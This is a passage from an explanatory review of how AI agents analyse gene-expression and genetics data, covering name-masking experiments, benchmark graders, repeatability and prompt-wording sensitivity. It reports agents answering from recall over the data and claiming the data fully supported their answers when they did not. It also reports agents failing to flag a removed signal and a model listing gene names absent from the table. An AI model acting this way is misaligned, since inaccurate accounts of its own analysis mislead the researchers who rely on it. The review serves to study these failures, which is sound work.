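To test whether the agents' knowledge of the genes interfered with their use of the data, Zhang and Li replaced every gene symbol in ten of the questions with a meaningless code. They used the same codes in the data, question, options and background, and removed other gene identifiers from the files. The reference statistic still supported the same options. SciGym hides molecule names in a similar way, but in this study the agents also answered the same questions with the names visible, so the two conditions can be compared.

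The table gives the results in per cent, with visible names first and hidden names second.

| Measure | Claude agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94 / 91 | 100 / 93 | 90 / 83 |
| Correct without data | 87 / 27 | 87 / 30 | 87 / 27 |
| Follows reversed evidence | 58 / 93 | 53 / 93 | 53 / 87 |
| Score on withdrawn data | 79 / 52 | 90 / 50 | 83 / 50 |
| EGA | 39 / 69 | 20 / 57 | 23 / 53 |

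Without data, hiding the names reduced the agents' accuracy to about the level of guessing. With data, the agents did almost as well with the names hidden as with them visible, and hiding the names raised the share of runs in which the Claude agents followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore do the analysis, but seeing the names often kept them from following the result.

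Zhang and Li consider competing knowledge an important explanation but not necessarily the only one, because hiding the names removes other clues too. It also removes any reason to suspect a labelling error. An agent that sees high PAX7 expression in endothelial cells may doubt the file, but it has no such reason when the gene is identified only by a code. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an agent reasonably distrusted the data or failed to use it.

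One question remained easy even when names were hidden. The models identified the study from its background and reproduced its finding about macular degeneration, an eye disease, so they answered correctly without data 80% of the time. Excluding this question hardly changes the other results.

Hiding names helped less when the evidence was removed. Agents still checked the three remaining genes, found that none fit, and chose the missing one.

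### Genetics problems with invented data

Recall also helps little when the data are simulated. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026), developed at OpenAI, contains 129 genetics and biomedical problems with simulated data. It avoids well-known textbook examples so that models cannot rely on memorised solutions. In one problem, an agent has to estimate the risk that a couple will have a child with a genetic disease after one partner tests negative. The agent must correct for errors in the test and for the fact that only some of the possible partners were tested.

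GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. Models often noticed a warning sign in the data but did not change their analysis. Something similar seems to happen in chemistry. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, agents in a 2026 study ignored evidence at least once in 68% of 619 tasks, and changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. That study did not include reasoning models, so newer systems may do better.

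Zhang and Li used four GeneBench-Pro problems, chosen because an edit to the data changes the true answer in a known way. One problem compares how strongly two stretches of DNA come into contact in patients and in healthy controls. Swapping the two groups changes the correct difference from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it, so it clearly responded to the data, but both answers were too far off to pass.

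On the original data, Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none. Across the three models, 53% of answers changed in the expected way when the evidence was reversed. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed at a similar rate, 47%. Zhang and Li conclude that poor analysis limits agents on these problems more than competing knowledge does. This result is tentative because it covers only four problems.

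The Claude agents also overlooked some missing evidence in these problems. In two of them, the researchers randomly reassigned the genetic data or the measured traits, which destroyed the relationship the agent was meant to estimate. The agents reported no effect, which fits the edited data, but never pointed out that the signal was gone. *BioAgent Bench* also reports failures when researchers corrupt the input files or add decoys, even though the agents can usually complete the analysis.

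### Blind spots in scores and model judges

Some benchmarks use a language model as a judge to grade the whole analysis. In principle, such a judge could notice that an answer does not follow from the agent's results. Zhang and Li tested this with the flip AUC, the probability that a run that follows reversed evidence gets a higher score than one that does not, with ties counting as half:

flip AUC = P(score of follower > score of non-follower) + ½ P(scores are equal)

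A good grader should have a flip AUC close to 1. The benchmark's own score had a flip AUC of 0.11, which is unsurprising because its answer key still lists the original answer. Model judges did about as poorly, which is more troubling. Opus 5.5 scored 0.12 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.10, although both could read a condensed record of the agent's work. However, they were also given the original answer key and were not told that the data had been edited.

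In one run, Sonnet 5 reported that the gene TMPRSS2 was missing and that its answer was based partly on prior knowledge. The run received full marks on the benchmark and 6 out of 10 from the Opus judge.

When Zhang and Li told the judges that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer, even if the answer matched the key, the flip AUC rose to 0.83 for Opus and 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With these instructions, the TMPRSS2 run received 2 out of 10.

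Another remedy is to let the agent decline to answer. Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", and the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. Their score on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing applies here, since an agent without this option gains nothing by admitting that the evidence is missing. The option had little effect in runs with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer.

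Agents claimed that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of runs that followed the reversed evidence, compared with 13% of runs that kept the original answer. Asking an agent how well the data support its answer is therefore an easy check, though a claim of full support can still be wrong.

### From famous genes to little-studied ones

The 18 questions are an unusual sample. Each can be answered with one calculation and has a fixed list of options, whereas an agent that had to name a marker from thousands of genes could not rely on elimination. Most concern well-known biology, and the models may have known more of the answers than is typical for BAISBench. Without data, GPT-5 got 53% of the full set right and the GPT-5.6 models got about 80% of these 18 right, although the newer models may simply know more.

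The sample is also small, so the estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 follows reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. Half of the Claude runs on the original data took 30 seconds or less, and agents might check their results more carefully in a longer analysis.

No one has repeated the test on little-studied genes, so any conclusion about them is an inference. A model cannot recall the answer for such genes, so a high score on well-studied biology may not predict its performance on them.

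Accuracy would probably fall further on harder analyses. The Claude agents still answered 91% of the questions correctly when names were hidden, so they might do well on an obscure gene when a simple comparison of cell groups is enough. No single calculation could answer the other 171 BAISBench questions, and the low scores on GeneBench-Pro suggest that agents would struggle with harder analyses when they can't rely on recall.

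Agents may also be more willing to follow the data when they have no expectation about a gene. Zhang and Li's results hint at this, but only when one question is excluded. Across all questions, Claude runs followed reversed evidence 62% of the time when the agent had known the answer without data and 57% of the time (16 of 28 runs) when it had not. Nine of those 28 runs came from a question with two defensible analyses, on which no run followed the reversal. Without that question, the second figure is 84% (16 of 19 runs). Most of these runs come from two questions, so the evidence is weak.

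Hiding gene names is also an imperfect test of how agents handle little-studied biology. The hidden genes included well-established markers, which tend to give a clear signal, while a little-studied gene may be detectable in only a few cells. The files also still included cell-type names. In a poorly described tissue or organism, an agent may first have to identify the cell types, usually by recalling marker genes. In a separate BAISBench task, agents had to label cells from their own knowledge, and Luo and colleagues found that most did well on heart tissue but poorly on ovary. They did not examine whether the amount of published research explains the difference.

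A direct test would apply the same edits to genes that appear in few papers while leaving their names visible. It should include questions without answer options, so that an agent cannot find the right gene by ruling out three famous ones.

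## Ranking genes from one table under different prompts

Changing only the separator or capitalization in a prompt could strongly affect the output of early open models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared ten equivalent formats on 53 tasks and found a median gap of 7.5 percentage points between the best and worst formats. For one model, LLaMA-2-13B, the gap was up to 76 points.

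Wording still affects the accuracy of newer models, though how much depends on the model. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways. The worst of the three lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typos and similar damage to words lowered accuracy more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively.

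A model's accuracy can also stay the same while its answers change, if the questions it newly gets wrong are balanced by others it newly gets right. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues split the variance of the results into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pᵢ is the share of prompt versions in which the model answers question i correctly. The second term measures how much correctness varies across prompt versions of the same question. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this term is zero if the model always gets the same 80% of questions right, and it accounts for all the variance if the model gets every question right in 80% of the versions. It accounted for more than 25% of the variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits, because each version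 ran only once and some of the changes in correctness may have been random.

Rewording a prompt affects the newest models much more in some tests than in others. In *AlienBench* (2026), where models describe an alien creature, GPT-6 Astra's average novelty score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 across six wordings, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.8 to 6.6. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models' choices across 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a painting out of the rain first. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a set of true-or-false questions about software versions, accuracy changed by at most 4.2 points across three phrasings. Wording may matter more for open-ended requests, such as one for "promising" genes.

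### Three models and one table

Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 the same table of expression statistics and asked them for lists of genes. The data came from lung tumours and the lymph nodes that drain them. DESeq2, a standard statistical program, had compared gene expression between the groups and calculated several numbers for each gene. Two of them matter here:

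- **Log2 fold change** is the size of the effect. A value of 1 means that expression doubled, and −1 means that it halved.
- **Adjusted p-value** is a p-value corrected for the large number of genes tested. If a researcher accepts every gene with a value of 0.05 or less, on average no more than about 5% of the accepted genes should be false positives.

The differences in this data set were weak. No gene had an adjusted p-value of 0.05 or less, 35 genes had values between 0.05 and 0.10, and 127 had values between 0.05 and 0.15.

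The models had no tools and were prompted to use only the table. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and compared the lists with a reference calculated from the DESeq2 results. The scores below are Jaccard indices, except in the last row, which gives counts.

| Request | What is compared | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes at 0.05 or less | List and reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
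| Genes from 0.05 to 0.10 | List and reference | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 of the 127 genes | List and reference | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 of the 127 genes | Lists from repeated runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top 20, two versions of the prompt | Lists from the two versions | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Ranked list | Names not in the table, per run | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Riasat concludes that a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. The requests with a fixed threshold support this best, because they have only one correct answer.

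The correct answer to the first request was an empty list, which GPT-5.2 and Gemini gave. According to the paper, Claude "fails to recover DE genes" (differentially expressed genes), but there were none to recover. Claude's score of 0.00 implies that it listed genes that did not qualify. The request resembles the *SciHorizon-Gene* questions with no recorded answer, except that here the table shows that no genes qualified.

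For the second request, the paper also reports the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared genes divided by the size of the smaller list. Combined with the Jaccard index, it can be used to work out how long the models' lists were. GPT-5.2 had an overlap coefficient of 0.74, which is consistent with finding 26 of the 35 correct genes. Its Jaccard index was 0.47, so the two lists together must have contained 55 distinct genes (26/55 ≈ 0.47). GPT-5.2 must therefore have listed 46 genes, 20 of them wrong.

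Gemini had an overlap coefficient of 1.00 and a Jaccard index of 0.28. It would get the same scores by listing all 127 genes up to 0.15 (35/127 ≈ 0.28), so it probably ignored the upper limit.

### Two versions of a top-20 request

If two lists of 20 genes share k genes, they contain 40 − k distinct genes, so

J = k / (40 − k), and k = 40J / (1 + J)

The scores for the two prompt versions therefore correspond to about 17 shared genes for GPT-5.2, 3 for Gemini and 20 for Claude. At first sight, Gemini seems extremely sensitive to wording and Claude not sensitive at all.

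The two prompts set different ranking criteria. The first instructs the model to choose the most likely true positives "using both effect size (|log2FoldChange|) and statistical evidence (padj)", where padj is the adjusted p-value. The second instructs it to rank primarily by effect size and use the adjusted p-value only to break ties or near-ties. A program that followed each prompt exactly could return two very different lists. Riasat describes the prompts as semantically equivalent in one place but acknowledges elsewhere that they imply different priorities.

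Gemini's two lists may even have shared so few genes because it followed instructions. In the earlier top-20 test, which used the same task description as the first version, its list matched a ranking by adjusted p-value alone. If it ranked genes the same way here and then switched to effect size for the second version, we would expect little overlap. Two unrelated rankings of 127 genes would share about 20 × 20/127 ≈ 3 genes in their top 20, and Gemini's lists shared 3.

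GPT-5.2 may have relied mostly on effect size both times. That would explain why its two lists were so similar, and why its list in the earlier test shared only 5 genes with the reference. It would also be a reasonable reading of "both". One simple way to combine the two numbers is to multiply them:

score = |log2 fold change| × −log₁₀(adjusted p-value)

For the 127 genes, the second factor varies only between about 0.8 and 1.3, while fold changes can differ much more. A gene with a fold change of 3 and an adjusted p-value of 0.14 scores 2.6, while a gene with a fold change of 0.4 and an adjusted p-value of 0.051 scores 0.5. The ranking would therefore depend mainly on fold change, although the formula also uses the p-value.

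This also makes the reference for the top-20 request questionable. Riasat ranked the genes by adjusted p-value alone, although the prompt asked for both criteria. Gemini's perfect score may mean it ignored the other criterion, and GPT-5.2's score of 0.14 is not good evidence of a mistake.

The prompts also asked the models for one sentence describing the rule they used. These sentences could help to settle the question, but Riasat did not include them in the quantitative analysis. Although a sentence may not describe what the model did, one can calculate the list that the stated rule would produce and compare it with the model's list.

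The study also allows a better test of wording, which the paper does not report. The earlier top-20 prompt and the first of the two versions differ only in a few added rules, such as "Output exactly 20 unique genes". Riasat has released the outputs, so anyone can check whether these rules changed the lists, though the result would cover only one pair of prompts and one data set.

### What ten identical runs can show

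Riasat ran the models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose the most probable next fragment of text instead of picking partly at random, so near-identical runs are expected. *SemVerBench* also used this setting, and accuracy varied by only 0.4 to 3.3 points between three runs. Its developers warn that this variation understates the true uncertainty, so they based their margins of error on the number of questions instead.

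The ten runs of a prompt in Riasat's study are therefore closer to one observation than to ten. They do rule out random variation as an explanation for the difference between Gemini's two lists, but they give little idea of how stable the models would be in a chat window or an agent, where some randomness is common.

A chat model's ordinary randomness can change its answer to the same question. In *Assessing GPT-4 for cell type annotation in single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Hou and Ji (2024) repeatedly gave GPT-4 the same marker genes and asked for the cell type. On average, the most common answer for a cell type made up 85% of the answers. Some of the others were only more specific names for the same cells. For example, GPT-4 answered "endothelial cells" eight times and "blood vascular endothelial cells" once.

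### Twenty names that were not in the table

Claude Opus 4.5 returned 20 names per run that did not appear in the table. Riasat calls them hallucinated identifiers and notes that they looked like ordinary gene names and recurred from run to run. The test only checks whether a name is in the table, so some may be real genes.

One possible explanation is that Claude never received a readable copy of the table, or did not read it. This would account for all of Claude's results:

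- It listed genes when none met the threshold.
- It found none of the 35 genes in the second request.
- Its top-20 list shared no genes with the reference. If it had picked 20 of the 127 genes at random, the chance of this would be only about 2%.
- It returned the same list for both versions of the prompt, even though they asked for different rankings.

If this is right, Claude's score of 1.00 on the wording test does not reflect robustness, because a model that lists the same 20 names whatever the prompt will always score 1.00.

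Even if the table was missing, the model should have reported that it had no usable data, just as Zhang and Li's agents should have reported that PECAM1 was missing. But the fix depends on the cause. If the file did not arrive or was cut off, the upload needs to be repaired and checked. If the model read the table and still invented names, the problem lies in the model. One could tell which happened by first asking the model to copy a few specified rows, or by repeating the test with a table of only 127 rows pasted directly into the prompt.

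Software can catch gene names that are not in the table by running the kind of check that BioDiscoveryAgent runs before it accepts a batch. This check would not have caught GPT-5.2's 20 wrong genes in the second request, because all 20 were in the table.

### Letting code read the table

An agent that can run code can select the genes with a one-line filter instead of picking them out by reading. A filter that keeps rows with an adjusted p-value above 0.05 and no higher than 0.10 returns the same 35 genes each time, and every name comes from the table. This would prevent most of the clear errors in Riasat's study.

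*BioAgent Bench* gives an idea of how repeatable such work is. The researchers ran a GPT-5.2 agent four times on nine of the benchmark's ten tasks, each of which requires a complete analysis. One task was to use DESeq2 to find genes whose expression differs between two forms of growth in the yeast *Candida parapsilosis*. The gene lists from the four runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.978. The lists may have been similar partly because they included most of the genes tested, but the numbers in them, such as fold changes and p-values, also had a correlation of 0.995.

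Other tasks were much less repeatable:

| Task | Jaccard index between runs |
|---|---|
| Variant that causes cystic fibrosis | 1.000 |
| Amounts of RNA in simulated data | 1.000 |
| Expression differences in yeast | 0.978 |
| Viruses in a dolphin sample | 0.667 |
| Bacterial groups in two water samples | 0.395 |
| Shared pathways in three mouse models of Alzheimer's disease | 0.160 |
| Muscle cells before and after exercise | 0.114 |
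| Gene clusters in *Micrococcus* bacteria | 0.004 |
| Mutations in evolved *E. coli* | 0.000 |

The average for these nine tasks is 0.48. The paper gives 0.43, apparently because it counts the tenth task, which ran only once, as zero.

Code therefore makes each step repeatable, but an agent can still choose different steps on each run. In the RNA task, all four runs used the same program, but one kept duplicate sequences and another switched on two corrections for measurement bias. The final lists still contained the same RNA molecules, though such differences can accumulate in a longer analysis. For Riasat's top-20 request, an agent would also have to decide what "both effect size and statistical evidence" means before writing the formula, unless the user gave the formula in the prompt.

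Here too, a repeatable result can still be wrong. The main score in *BioAgent Bench* is the share of steps completed, and the model that graded the work was instructed to prioritize completion over correct results. An agent with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on this measure. This at least shows that the model can handle data files when it has suitable tools, which makes it more plausible that something went wrong with the table in Riasat's study.

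### Unnecessary text, decoys and damaged files

To test whether distractions affect an agent, *BioAgent Bench* also placed 808 to 1,877 words of background in front of each task. The text was related to the topic but not needed. For the comparison of water samples, it explained at length what a microbial community is and what relative abundance means.

The share of steps completed fell by 28 percentage points on average. In three tasks, it fell from 100% to zero because the agent kept restating the task and then stopped without doing it. One of these was the yeast task, where the four normal runs had been almost identical, so an agent that gives very repeatable results with one prompt can still fail completely with a longer version of it.

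These results are uncertain because the agent ran each task only once with the added text. In the *E. coli* task, completion rose by 75 points, and it is hard to see why irrelevant background would help so much. Chance probably contributed to some of the large drops too.

Decoy files caused fewer problems, and the agent ignored them in eight of the ten tasks. In the *Micrococcus* task, it selected every file with a certain ending, which included the genome of an organism that did not belong in the analysis. In the comparison of water samples, it used a database of viruses to identify bacteria.

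The agent noticed damaged input files in seven tasks but often continued the analysis. In the cystic fibrosis task, it did not notice that the sample information was scrambled, and its results were wrong. This was one of the two tasks in which normal runs agreed perfectly.

None of these tests reworded the task. Extra text makes the prompt longer and may make the instructions harder to find, so the 28-point drop doesn't show how a paraphrase of the same length would affect the agent.

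### Prompts in single-cell analysis

Two studies of single-cell analysis compared prompts, but neither used true paraphrases. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 50 tasks with three levels of instruction. The basic prompt described the task, the data and the required output. The second level added key requirements, such as a preprocessing step, and the third also outlined the main steps of the analysis.

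With Grok 3 beta as the backbone, the more detailed prompts raised the overall score by 2–15% in two agent frameworks and lowered it slightly in a third. They improved the plans and the code but did not significantly increase the share of tasks completed successfully. In some longer analyses, agents made mistakes in steps they had done correctly with the basic prompt.

Liu and colleagues conclude that prompts affected performance more than a change of data set or repeated runs did. Each prompt level gave the agent more information, so the comparison measures the value of instructions as well as sensitivity to wording. In three runs with Grok 3 beta and GPT-4.1, agreement with the reference analysis stayed the same for most tasks and varied by no more than 10% for the rest. Yet even the best combination of model and framework reached an agreement of only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some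 of the differences from the reference may reflect legitimate choices, such as how strictly to filter out poor-quality cells.

Hou and Ji compared three ways of asking GPT-4 to name cell types: a basic prompt, the same prompt with an example of how to reason from a marker gene, and the most common answer from five runs of the basic prompt. All three were similarly accurate. They also found that two 2023 versions of GPT-4 usually agreed equally well with human experts. However, the prompts for the two versions differed slightly, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the wording.

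The number of genes in the prompt can also affect accuracy. GPT-4 did best with the top ten marker genes, and *scPilot* (2026) reports the same for two other models on a set of blood cells. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 0.50 with five genes, 0.60 with ten and 0.54 with twenty, while the accuracy of o1, a stronger model, stayed between 0.75 and 0.79. Changing the number of genes changes the evidence the model receives, so these comparisons do not test wording either.

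### Wording and little-studied genes

No published study seems to have tested whether prompt wording matters more for little-studied genes, cell types or organisms. Hou and Ji found that GPT-4 matched the experts' exact label less often for subtypes, such as CD4 memory T cells, than for major types, such as T cells. But they compared the three prompts only by their average scores, so it is unclear whether the prompt mattered more for subtypes.

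The closest evidence comes from outside biology. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) varied six parts of a prompt, such as the definition of the topic and the rules for classifying a text. These changes often affected models' responses more for texts that human annotators had found ambiguous, although the strength and direction of the relationship differed between models. However, obscure genes are not necessarily ambiguous, since a gene with only two papers may have a clear and undisputed function.

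A model that has almost no pretrained knowledge of a gene may respond to minor cues in the prompt, which would make its answers less stable. If the prompt includes data, though, its answers could be more stable because there is little prior knowledge to conflict with the data. When code selects the genes from a table by a fixed rule, the amount of literature on them should make no difference. The poor repeatability of the *E. coli* task in *BioAgent Bench* shows that results can vary a lot even for one of the best-studied organisms.

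A direct test would give an agent several paraphrases of the same question about well-studied and little-studied genes, with people checking that the paraphrases really ask for the same thing. It would run each one several times and calculate

wording effect = average J between runs of the same prompt − average J between runs of different paraphrases

separately for the two groups of genes. It should also compare the answers with a reference, because a model that always returns the same famous genes would have a wording effect of zero.

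A smaller first step, possible with Riasat's released data, would be to count the papers about each of the 127 genes and check whether GPT-5.2's 20 wrong choices in the second request were better studied than the genes it missed. If so, pretrained knowledge may have influenced the list despite the instruction to use only the table.
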